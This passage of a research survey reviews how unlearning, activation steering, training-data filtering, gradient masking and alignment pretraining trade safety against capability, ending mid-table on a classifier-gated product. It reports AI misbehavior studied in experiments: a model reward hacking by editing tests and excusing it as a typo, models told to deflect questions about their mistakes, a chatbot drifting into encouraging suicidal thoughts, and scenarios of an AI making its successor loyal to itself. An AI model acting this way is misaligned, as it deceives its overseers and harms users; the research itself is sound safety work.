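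Other results contradict this as a general rule. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model treated with a method called JensUn could answer only 3 percent of the target questions, even after further training. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's 53 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. With half as many unlearning steps, the removal didn't last, and the judge preferred the model's answers slightly less often, 48 percent of the time. More durable removal therefore brought no visible loss of quality in that experiment. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports a technique that made removal more durable while preserving MMLU scores, although another technique it tested often made the model less useful.

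There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that thorough removal must reduce general capability. A model that never saw the forget set has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) found that such models were slow to learn the missing data. These models also set the standard for how well an unlearned model should perform. Complete removal therefore needn't reduce capability any more than never training on the data would. The difficulty is reaching that state from a model in which the knowledge is already mixed with everything else.

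The unlearning method affects which facts survive. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) found that facts with many connections to other facts were more likely than isolated ones to survive a method that overwrites answers, but less likely to survive one based on gradient ascent. A method that disrupts shared structure may remove well-connected knowledge more thoroughly, but it also puts more neighboring knowledge at risk.

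Jin and colleagues first tried to undo the mixing by moving hazardous knowledge into new parts of the network, then deleted those parts. This lowered the Qwen3.5 model's hazardous biology score by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than 3 points. Further training raised the hazardous score only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent, a much smaller rebound than after RMU. But MMLU averages over all subjects, so a small change in the score can accompany a large loss in one subject. Zephyr's score fell by just one point when it lost its virology knowledge.

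## Steering a model's internal activations

Unlike unlearning, steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so a developer can easily adjust or undo it. In October 2026, researchers compared 19 steering methods with simpler alternatives on two small models. Any method that had a stronger effect than a written instruction also caused larger side effects. How much capability a model loses depends heavily on how the developer steers it. One method for making a 70-billion-weight model honest lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. A gentler version lowered the score by only 3 points, but the model was less honest than with the stronger version.

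### Computing a steering vector

To build a steering vector for honesty, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same questions, one honest and one dishonest. The developer runs the model on both and records the activations at one layer. The vector is the average difference between them:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the honest and the dishonest answer. Later, while the model is answering users, the software adds a multiple of the vector at the same layer:

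h′ = h + α × v

A positive α pushes the model toward honesty, and a negative α pushes it away. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example.

| | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Pair 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 1) | (3, −2, 1) |
| Average | | | (2, −1, 0) |

With α at 0.5, the activation (1, 2, 3) becomes (2, 1.5, 3). The differences in the third number cancel out, so steering doesn't change it. The second number differs in only one pair, which may be an accident of that question, but the difference still ends up in the vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used between 204 and 900 pairs for each behavior, enough for most such accidents to average out. But anything that regularly accompanies honesty stays in the vector. If honest answers also tend to be longer, the vector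 will probably make answers longer too.

The same α can be a small push at one layer and a large one at another, because activations differ in size between layers. Raj therefore divides the length of the push by the typical length of an activation at that layer. In the example, the push is 1.12 long and the activation is 3.74, so the ratio is about 0.3.

### SteerScope

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built a set of tests called SteerScope to measure what steering damages. They compared 23 methods on the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights: 19 that change activations, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of further training. Each method was meant to make the model bring a chosen concept into its answers, whatever the question. For instance, a model steered toward sailing might mention boats in a pasta recipe. They tested most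 methods on 500 concepts.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven other measures tracked side effects:

- relevance to the question and fluency, which GPT-4o-mini also graded from 0 to 2
- scores on MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following precise instructions)
- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
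- how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones

The other three of the 15 measures covered how well the effect carried over to other languages, how much training data a method needed, and how much the choice of examples mattered.

Yang and colleagues combined the eleven side effects into one number:

composite side effect = average of (score before − score after) / (length of the scale)

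The composite reverses the sign for measures such as bias, where a higher score is worse. A composite of 0.12 means the measures worsened by an average of 12 percent of their scales. Like an overall MMLU score, the composite can hide a large loss on a few measures.

One of the strongest activation methods, A-PSR, uses trained vectors and varies their strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. The main alternative was to put an instruction before the question, written by another AI model for each concept. The table shows results for the larger model on English prompts, using 50 of the concepts.

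| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average difference, as in the example above | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The task tends to reduce relevance somewhat, since a recipe that mentions boats is a slightly worse answer to a question about pasta. But the loss can be small, as it was with the instruction written for each concept. A-PSR had a stronger effect and lost more relevance. The plain average-difference vector lost almost as much relevance as it gained in concept score. Methods that trained their vectors generally had a better trade-off than those that computed them directly from activations.

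In both models, every activation method that had a stronger effect than the written instruction also had a larger composite side effect. This result depends little on weighting all eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8 percent of them no other method beat the written instruction on both effect and side effects. With weightings concentrated on a few measures, the figure was 89 percent for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger.

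Side effects generally grew as the researchers increased the steering strength, but at low strength some vectors improved scores on unrelated tests. When Yang and colleagues reversed those vectors in the smaller model, the gains on MMLU disappeared or turned into losses. A general disturbance of the network would have had much the same effect in either direction, so the concepts seem to be linked to the abilities that MMLU tests.

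The results may not carry over to leading models, which are far larger than either version of Gemma 2. Steering with A-PSR reduced the relevance of answers by 0.48 in the smaller Gemma and 0.20 in the larger, and the written instruction reduced it by 0.11 and 0.04, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Yang and colleagues also used only the easiest level of MATH problems, so they could have missed damage to harder reasoning. The methods that steer at a single layer all used layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger, and some might have done better at a different layer.

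Making a model mention a concept is quite different from stopping it from lying. If someone else controls the model's instructions, a written instruction is little use as a safeguard, but steering might still work.

### Why honesty cost more than compassion

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B to behave badly and then tried to correct it by steering. In the honesty test, the model played an assistant that had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and was told to deflect questions about it. In the compassion test, it was told to be dismissive toward distressed users.

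They measured how far each token's activation lay along the steering vector, and used a simple classifier to place a boundary between good and bad answers. They then compared three methods:

- Plain steering adds the same push to every token.
- Target steering moves every token below the boundary to one fixed point on the good side.
- Mirror steering moves a token across the boundary in proportion to its distance below it.

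Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 10. Target steering moves a token at −4 by 14 units and a token at −0.1 by 10.1 units. Mirror steering at its basic strength moves the same tokens by 8 and 0.2 units. Neither method moves tokens above the boundary.

The table shows how another AI model rated honesty and compassion on a scale from 0 to 100. With good instructions and no steering, the tested model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

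| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Plain | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Target steering lowered the MMLU score by 16 points for honesty and 4 for compassion. Herbster and colleagues attribute the difference to where the boundary lies. An ordinary exam question is neither honest nor dishonest, but in Llama the activations for such text fell below the honesty boundary or close to it. Target steering therefore moved many of them a long way when nothing needed correcting. Mirror steering hardly moved the ones just below the boundary. The honesty target was also 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer, compared with 24 for compassion, which may have lowered the score further.

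Target steering toward honesty preserved general capability in Qwen3.6-27B, so it does not always cause the large loss seen in Llama. A developer might avoid much of that loss by including ordinary text when setting the boundary.

Mirror steering looks much better than target steering on MMLU, but it recovered only 38 of the 69 points of honesty that the bad instructions had removed, while target steering recovered 53. A fair comparison would adjust both methods until the model was equally honest. The case for mirror steering is stronger for compassion, where it recovered 46 of 56 points and barely lowered the MMLU score.

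Someone reading the model's answers would have seen little sign of the 16-point loss. The judge rated their coherence at 87 out of 100 under target steering, compared with 95 for the well-instructed model. Short tests can also miss other damage. In ten-turn conversations run by Herbster and colleagues, plain steering toward compassion made the model increasingly repetitive. The share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4 to 18 percent.

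Herbster and colleagues also steered models playing *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by deceiving the other players. Steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49 percent to 95 percent with target steering and 80 percent with mirror steering. They attribute the increase to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces capability. Their own MMLU result contradicts that claim for target steering, and an impostor that reasons badly will also lose more games. The mirror result is therefore better evidence that honesty made the difference.

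### Activation capping

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar idea to keep chatbots in their usual character. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including a ghost, a bard and a consultant. For each model, they subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for its normal answers. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, points toward the helpful assistant that developers train models to be.

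Models can drift away from that end of the axis during a conversation, especially when a user is emotionally vulnerable or presses the model to reflect on its own workings. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Activation capping prevents this by setting a floor:

h′ = h + max(0, floor − position) × v

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and "position" is how far the activation lies along it. If the floor is 2, an activation at 1.5 gets a push of 0.5 and an activation at 3 gets none. Lu and colleagues put the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions they measured in sample responses.

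Capping made harmful and bizarre answers rarer without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic, following instructions and emotional understanding, and some scores rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the floor because it gave the best balance of safety and capability, so the same setting may do a little worse on new tests. These results are still much better than those of plain steering in Llama, probably because capping leaves most ordinary answers unchanged.

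A floor that suits one kind of text can be wrong for another, and Llama's honesty boundary had the same fault. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors set using English do not transfer to other languages. If a language's normal answers lie below the English floor, capping will alter them even when the model is behaving properly, and a developer who tested only in English would not see the harm.

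### Steering during training

A developer can also steer a model during training and leave it unsteered in use. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to control character traits such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated process that starts from a written description of the trait, collects activations with and without it, and takes the difference between the two averages as the vector. Developers can subtract the vector while the model runs, or watch for activations that move along it.

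Developers can also add the vector during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning an unwanted trait. Suppose the training examples contain useful medical advice in a flattering tone. Ordinary training would change the weights to produce both the advice and the flattery. If the developers add a flattery vector during training, the weights don't need to change to produce the flattery. When they remove the vector afterward, the model should still give the advice without having learned to flatter.

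This avoids the problem of steering the model on harmless text, because the finished model runs without steering. Training with the vector could still change the weights in a way that reduces capability. To find out, a developer would need to compare the finished model with one trained on the same examples without the vector.

### Predicting side effects on other behaviors

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behavior changes others, using 67 behaviors in three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They steered each behavior at five strengths, all low enough to keep the text coherent, and an AI judge scored the answers on all 67 behaviors from 1 to 4.

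Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs, depending on the model, showed a significant side effect. A typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors moved scores by only about 0.007. A single pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. For example, steering toward initiative or deeper explanation tended to make the model elaborate more and be less concise. Many of these side effects are changes of style, which may not make the model less capable.

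A common way to predict side effects is to calculate the cosine of the angle between two steering vectors, on the assumption that similar vectors have similar effects. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects. The best of five modified versions explained 23 percent.

The cosine between two steering vectors is the same whichever behavior the developer steers, so it can't capture side effects that depend on that choice. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 percent had effects in opposite directions.

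Raj found a similarly weak relationship in four other models. Across 1,176 measurements, the correlation between the cosine and the side effect was 0.29, and it fell to 0.04 when Raj ignored the effect's sign and compared only sizes. Young's theory of the alignment tax also uses the angle between directions, but it concerns abilities rather than judged behaviors, so these results don't refute it. They do suggest that an angle measured at one layer is a poor guide to how steering will affect the rest of the network.

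Ong and colleagues' own forecast tries to account for the rest of the network. Using ordinary, unsteered answers, they fitted a table of numbers, W, that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer. They also trained a probe, r, to recognize each behavior at the later layer. The forecast for the effect of steering behavior A on behavior B is

forecast = (W × vector for A) · (probe for B)

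where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Swapping A and B can change the answer, as it should. Among the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at predicting size. Simply knowing which behaviors usually react strongly to steering worked better.

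How separate a behavior is from general capability can also depend on the type of model. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) report in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that suppressing the internal refusal signal barely affected chat models' general capabilities but typically lowered reasoning models' scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30 percent.

### Choosing a strength under a capability limit

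Instead of predicting the damage, a developer can set a limit on it and look for the strongest effect within that limit. Raj tried this in November 2026 with four models of 7 to 8 billion weights and seven behaviors, including flattery, refusal and making things up. Steering each behavior up and down gave 56 cases. For each one, Raj did the following:

1. Choose the layer where steering changes the behavior most.
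2. Try several strengths there, and measure the change in accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.
3. For each test, take the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval, which is a pessimistic estimate of the change.
4. Pick the strength with the largest effect on the behavior for which all three pessimistic estimates stay within the limit. If none qualifies, don't steer.
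5. Fix that choice and check it on new questions.

| Permitted loss | Cases with any steering | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5 percent) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7 percent) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8 percent) |

A case passed only if the behavior changed as intended and the loss was acceptable on all three capability tests. With the 1-point limit, the behavior changed as intended in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures were on the capability tests.

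Some of those failures may reflect too few test questions rather than a real loss of capability. The MMLU and HellaSwag checks used 1,500 questions each. If steering changed 6 percent of the answers, half for the better and half for the worse, the true loss would be zero, but the pessimistic estimate would still be a loss of slightly more than 1 point, and the case would fail. Raj acknowledges this problem. Proving that a loss is below 1 point requires either more questions or an edit that changes very few answers.

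The limit preserved performance only on the tests that Raj used to set it. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 percent. Stronger pushes did more damage. Raj used only 64 GSM8K problems, so the result for any single case is uncertain, but 14 of the 56 cases showed a statistically significant drop, when chance alone would produce one or two.

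Steering may also fail to produce the intended behavior. Raj chose the settings using questions with two possible answers. When the models wrote freely, steering could still increase or reduce flattery, but the models made things up slightly more whether they were steered toward or away from doing so. A developer trying to stop a model from making things up could therefore reduce its capability and make the problem slightly worse.

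### Suppressing signs of failure and desperation

The experiment most similar to calming an aggressive patient tested how a model reacts when a task goes wrong. *Breaking Bad* (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B impossible programming tasks, on which models often cheat by editing the test that checks their work, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. The study computed one vector for a task going badly and another for desperation. These names refer to patterns in the activations and don't imply that the model feels anything.

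Steering along the "going badly" vector could make cheating more or less common. At moderate strengths, up to 0.25 in either direction, steering mainly changed how long the model kept trying honest fixes. Pushing toward "going badly" also made the model write more about frustration and failure. When the model cheated, it still edited the test and gave excuses such as a supposed typo. *Breaking Bad* treats this as a range where steering changes behavior without impairing the model.

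Stronger steering did impair it. At −0.5, which strongly suppresses the pattern, the model was largely unable to interpret failure. A programmer who can't tell that a test has failed has no reason to cheat, but also no reason to fix the code. Becky, the chimpanzee whose tantrums stopped after frontal lobe surgery, also seemed not to notice her errors, though this resemblance isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. The pattern that encourages the model to cheat also seems to carry information it needs to do the work, so a developer can weaken the pattern but probably can't remove it without making the model a worse programmer.

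## Training a model so that one domain can be removed

Refusal training, unlearning and steering all start from a model that has already learned the unwanted material. A developer can instead leave that material out of the training data, or train the model so that the material collects in a small part of the network that they can later delete. In 2025, researchers filtered hazardous biology out of the training text. The resulting model did no better than guessing on one test of the subject, and its scores on general benchmarks changed little. Another group trained six models with different degrees of separation between biology and other subjects, and found that unlearning biology did less damage in the more separated ones. These methods work on whole subjects, though, and don't help much when harmful and useful work require the same knowledge.

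### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of terms from papers related to biological threats and flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the text in the main stage of training and 9 percent in a shorter final stage. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the final stage and kept roughly half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

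They measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP biology questions, but found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the full test. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so a model can do much better than chance without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

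| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Gentler filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

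The strict filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the gentler one barely changed it. The 7-point gain on LAMBADA is odd, since removing virology shouldn't help a model guess the last word of a passage. It may come from the text that replaced the discarded documents, or from chance differences between separately trained models. Either way, a difference of one or two points in this table is weak evidence that removing virology affected general capability.

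The removal also lasted through further training of the filtered models, which ran for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. This is good evidence that thorough removal doesn't have to greatly reduce general capability, at least when the model never learns the material.

Discarding whole documents wastes useful text, however. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology. A classifier might mark the words "insert the catheter" in an otherwise ordinary article, and placeholders would replace those words in the training text.

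They converted the model's loss on medical text into an amount of compute, meaning the calculation that goes into training:

equivalent compute = compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / compute used to train the full ordinary model

A value of 5 percent means the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model trained with a twentieth of the compute. In the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, removing tokens reduced the equivalent compute for medicine to less than 1/7,000, while removing documents reduced it only to about 1/30.

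The token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, but its scores in other sciences and the humanities did not fall noticeably. When Rathi and Radford tried much more aggressive filters on smaller models, performance dropped in every area.

After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. One might expect a model that knows no medicine to be bad at recognizing medical questions, but Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text.

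### Confining a subject to part of the network

Filtering a subject out of the training data produces a model that lacks it for every user. A company that wanted to offer virology to vaccine researchers but not to the public would have to train a second model. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to avoid a second training run by controlling which weights each kind of text can change.

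Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. They tested it on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove:

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for biology. They set aside 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.
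2. When the model reads an article labeled as biology, run it normally and calculate how every weight should change, but apply only the changes to the reserved weights.
3. For a random tenth of the other articles, switch the reserved part off while the model reads. Only the general weights change, and they learn to work without the reserved part.
4. For the remaining articles, train normally, so that any weight can change.
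5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

In step 2, the update for each weight is

new weight = old weight − η × m × gradient

where m is 1 for a reserved weight and 0 for a general one.

Step 4 matters because labels are never perfect, and some articles outside the biology category contain biology. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize, unlabeled biology mostly changes the reserved weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent as many. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

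For the Wikipedia experiment, they compared their method with two filters. The table gives equivalent compute in percent, where 100 matches ordinary training.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 5 | 93 | 110 |
| Filter out biology and its neighbors | 4 | 33 | 115 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 1 | 62 | 95 |

The filtered models score above 100 on general knowledge because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained on other articles in place of those removed. The loss from masking was equivalent to about 5 percent of the training compute on general knowledge and 38 percent on subjects closely related to biology.

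Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking gives a better trade-off than either filter because it removed more biology at any given level of retained performance. This is a fair reading of their training curves, but a developer content with 5 percent on biology would do better with the simple filter, which kept nearly all the neighboring knowledge. Masking looks most useful when labels are poor or the material is dangerous enough to justify removing the last few percent.

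Like filtering, masking was hard to undo. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of biology text after masking, compared with 13 million after RMU, the unlearning method that makes activations on hazardous text useless.

Strict separation also made the model worse at biology before the deletion, even though the version with biology intact was meant for trusted users. With the reserved part still in place, the model's equivalent compute on biology was just 15 percent, so it would have been of little use to a biologist. A looser version, which used a larger reserved part and let training on biology change some of the shared weights, reached 70 percent before deletion and kept 12 percent afterwards.

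Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) deliberately allow some of this mixing in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject and sometimes lets text on that subject update the shared weights. They trained a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch any combination of modules on or off for a particular user.

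One GRAM training run nearly matched five separately trained models, each with different subjects filtered out, on both kept and removed subjects. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM limited the equivalent compute on removed subjects to 60 percent, compared with 85 percent for filtering. Both figures are high for removed subjects, but part of the score comes from general language ability rather than knowledge of virology.

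In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, performance on the removed subjects fell further below normal as the models grew, while performance on the kept subjects stayed close to normal. This is encouraging for larger models, but Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives preference training.

### A controlled test of entanglement

Many studies of unlearning find more damage to subjects close to the target than to distant ones, but that alone doesn't show that shared structure inside the model causes the damage. Close and distant subjects can differ in other ways too, as dogs and castles did in the image-erasure experiment.

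Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the subject, biology, fixed and varied the model. They trained six models of the same design, with 254 million weights each, on the same Wikipedia text. One had only ordinary training. The others used Selective Gradient Masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the steps. The researchers used masking only to separate biology from the rest, and did not delete the part of the model reserved for it.

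To check that the method worked, they compared the final-layer activations for biology articles with those for other articles. On all three measures, separation grew as masking increased, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 percent.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology while training on other text. It gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts badly, which restrains the runaway growth of plain gradient ascent. A token with a probability of one half counts for 93 percent of its usual weight, and one with a probability of one in a million counts for 25 percent.
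- Weight divergence regularization trains on other text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting values.
- RMU works as it did in the WMDP experiments.

The researchers compared the models at the point where unlearning had raised the loss on biology by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. With gradient ascent and with RMU, the loss on unrelated text rose about four times less in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With weight divergence it rose 1.3 times less, and the error ranges overlapped.

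This is causal evidence because the researchers decided how much masking each model received. The articles, the unlearning methods and the size of the network were the same throughout, so none of them can explain why the separated models were damaged less. Reducing the overlap helped, which it shouldn't have done if overlap were merely a sign that a subject is hard to remove for some other reason.

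Overlap may not have been the only thing that changed. Masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, which might make it easier to disrupt regardless of overlap. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have altered other properties of the models.

The separated models probably also knew less biology before deletion. Shilov and colleagues' fully masked model, which had the same design, reached only 15 percent equivalent compute on biology before deletion. A 0.4 rise in loss may not represent the same amount of forgetting in a model that knew less, and it's hard to say which way this would bias the comparison.

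The results for medicine, chemistry and environment were less consistent. Gradient ascent again did about four times more damage in the ordinary model, but RMU showed no clear pattern. A developer would worry most about these subjects, and none of the unlearning methods included them in the text to protect.

The experiment covers only one subject in six small models. In those models, RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to unrelated text as weight divergence did. This difference between methods was much larger than the difference separation made under any method.

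### Shaping behavior during pretraining

Removing text from the training data works less well for behavior than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that facts such as a laboratory procedure come from a small number of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents can't work out the facts. A model doesn't need such precise information to develop a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests.

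*Alignment Pretraining* tested the effects of removing and adding training text about AI, using models with 6.9 billion weights. Each of its 4,174 questions describes an AI assistant in a difficult position and offers two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the assistant's own. The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time on the main set of questions. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31 percent. Adding synthetic stories, articles and other documents in which AI systems choose well lowered it to 9 percent. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

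The rate of bad choices also fell from 40 to 6 percent on a separate set of questions. Unlike the main questions, these had no similar situations in the added documents, which suggests the model was not just repeating what it had read. The effect also survived later chat and safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the added documents.

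The table gives capability scores after all the training, depending on when the researchers added the documents.

| Test | None added | Throughout | Last tenth of training | Short extra stage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
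| Average of seven tests | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

The study describes this as a minimal safety tax, which is reasonable for the average but not for every test. Adding documents throughout training lowered scores on both ARC-Easy and PIQA by 11 points. PIQA has only two options per question, so a score of 55 is close to the 50 expected from guessing. The later additions lowered the MMLU score by 6 points.

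Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The model with AI discussion filtered out gives a rough idea of how much, since it scored within 2 points of the ordinary model on all four tests in the table. An 11-point drop is therefore probably real, though it could reflect trouble with the answer format as well as lost ability. The late additions offer the better tradeoff, because they kept most of the improvement in behavior and lost about 2 points on average.

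### Why dual-use knowledge is hard to separate

Some of the difficulty is in labeling the text. The word "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and only the surrounding text shows which. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of hazardous biology, but that only 44 percent of what it flags is hazardous. Better classifiers would flag less harmless text. Rathi and Radford point out a subtler problem. Their classifier finds text *about* a subject, but a developer wants to remove text that makes the model more capable of causing harm, and some of that text may not mention the subject.

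Even perfect labels wouldn't help when the same knowledge has both wanted and unwanted uses. Making vaccines requires much of the same knowledge as making biological weapons, so a document on growing viruses can't be classed entirely as knowledge to keep or knowledge to remove. The experiments here mostly avoid this problem by removing medicine, biology or virology as a whole. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that where wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method.

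Training on one subject also helps a model with neighboring subjects. Filtering only biology out of Wikipedia hurt the model's performance on medicine, chemistry and environment as much as a 7 percent cut in training compute would have, although it still trained on every article in those categories. Nobody edited the model's weights, so the loss came from the missing training data rather than from clumsy editing.

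A model can also use knowledge that it didn't learn in training if the prompt supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. This suggests that filtering didn't damage their ability to read and apply technical text, but it also means that a user with the right papers could supply the missing knowledge.

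O'Brien and colleagues suggest using this to give trusted users access to a database of the restricted material. GRAM's removable modules would allow a similar arrangement inside the model. Either arrangement would let an approved vaccine researcher use the knowledge without making it available to everyone, but a researcher without approval would still get the less capable system.

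## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the same weights with and without safeguards

Anthropic also gives different users different levels of access without removing anything from the model. In June 2026 it released one model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organizations. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, but classifiers passed requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On three of the four benchmarks for which Anthropic published both products' scores, the two were within half a point, and on the fourth Fable scored 3.7 points lower. People who work in the restricted subjects lost much more performance. Anthropic also began weakening some answers about AI development without telling the user, but it stopped hiding this within days.

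### How the fallback works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the two products, confirms that Mythos and Fable have identical weights. Fable's additional classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers).

The cybersecurity check has two stages. A probe, a small classifier, reads the model's internal activations on all traffic. When it flags something suspicious, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Unlike steering, the probe doesn't change the activations, so it can't interfere with the model's computation.

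In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 then answers in Fable's place and the user sees a notice. When companies build Fable into their own software, the request fails with a stated reason unless they have set up a fallback. Without one, a false alarm is as bad for them as over-refusal.

Because unflagged requests go to the same weights in both products, Fable's loss on any test should be

loss = share of requests that fall back × (Mythos's score on those requests − score after the fallback)

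The loss is zero if the classifiers never trigger, or if Opus does as well as Mythos on whatever they flag.

### The four benchmarks with both scores

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects, and SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified. OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer. Terminal-Bench 2.1 covers programming tasks done by typing commands.

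| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
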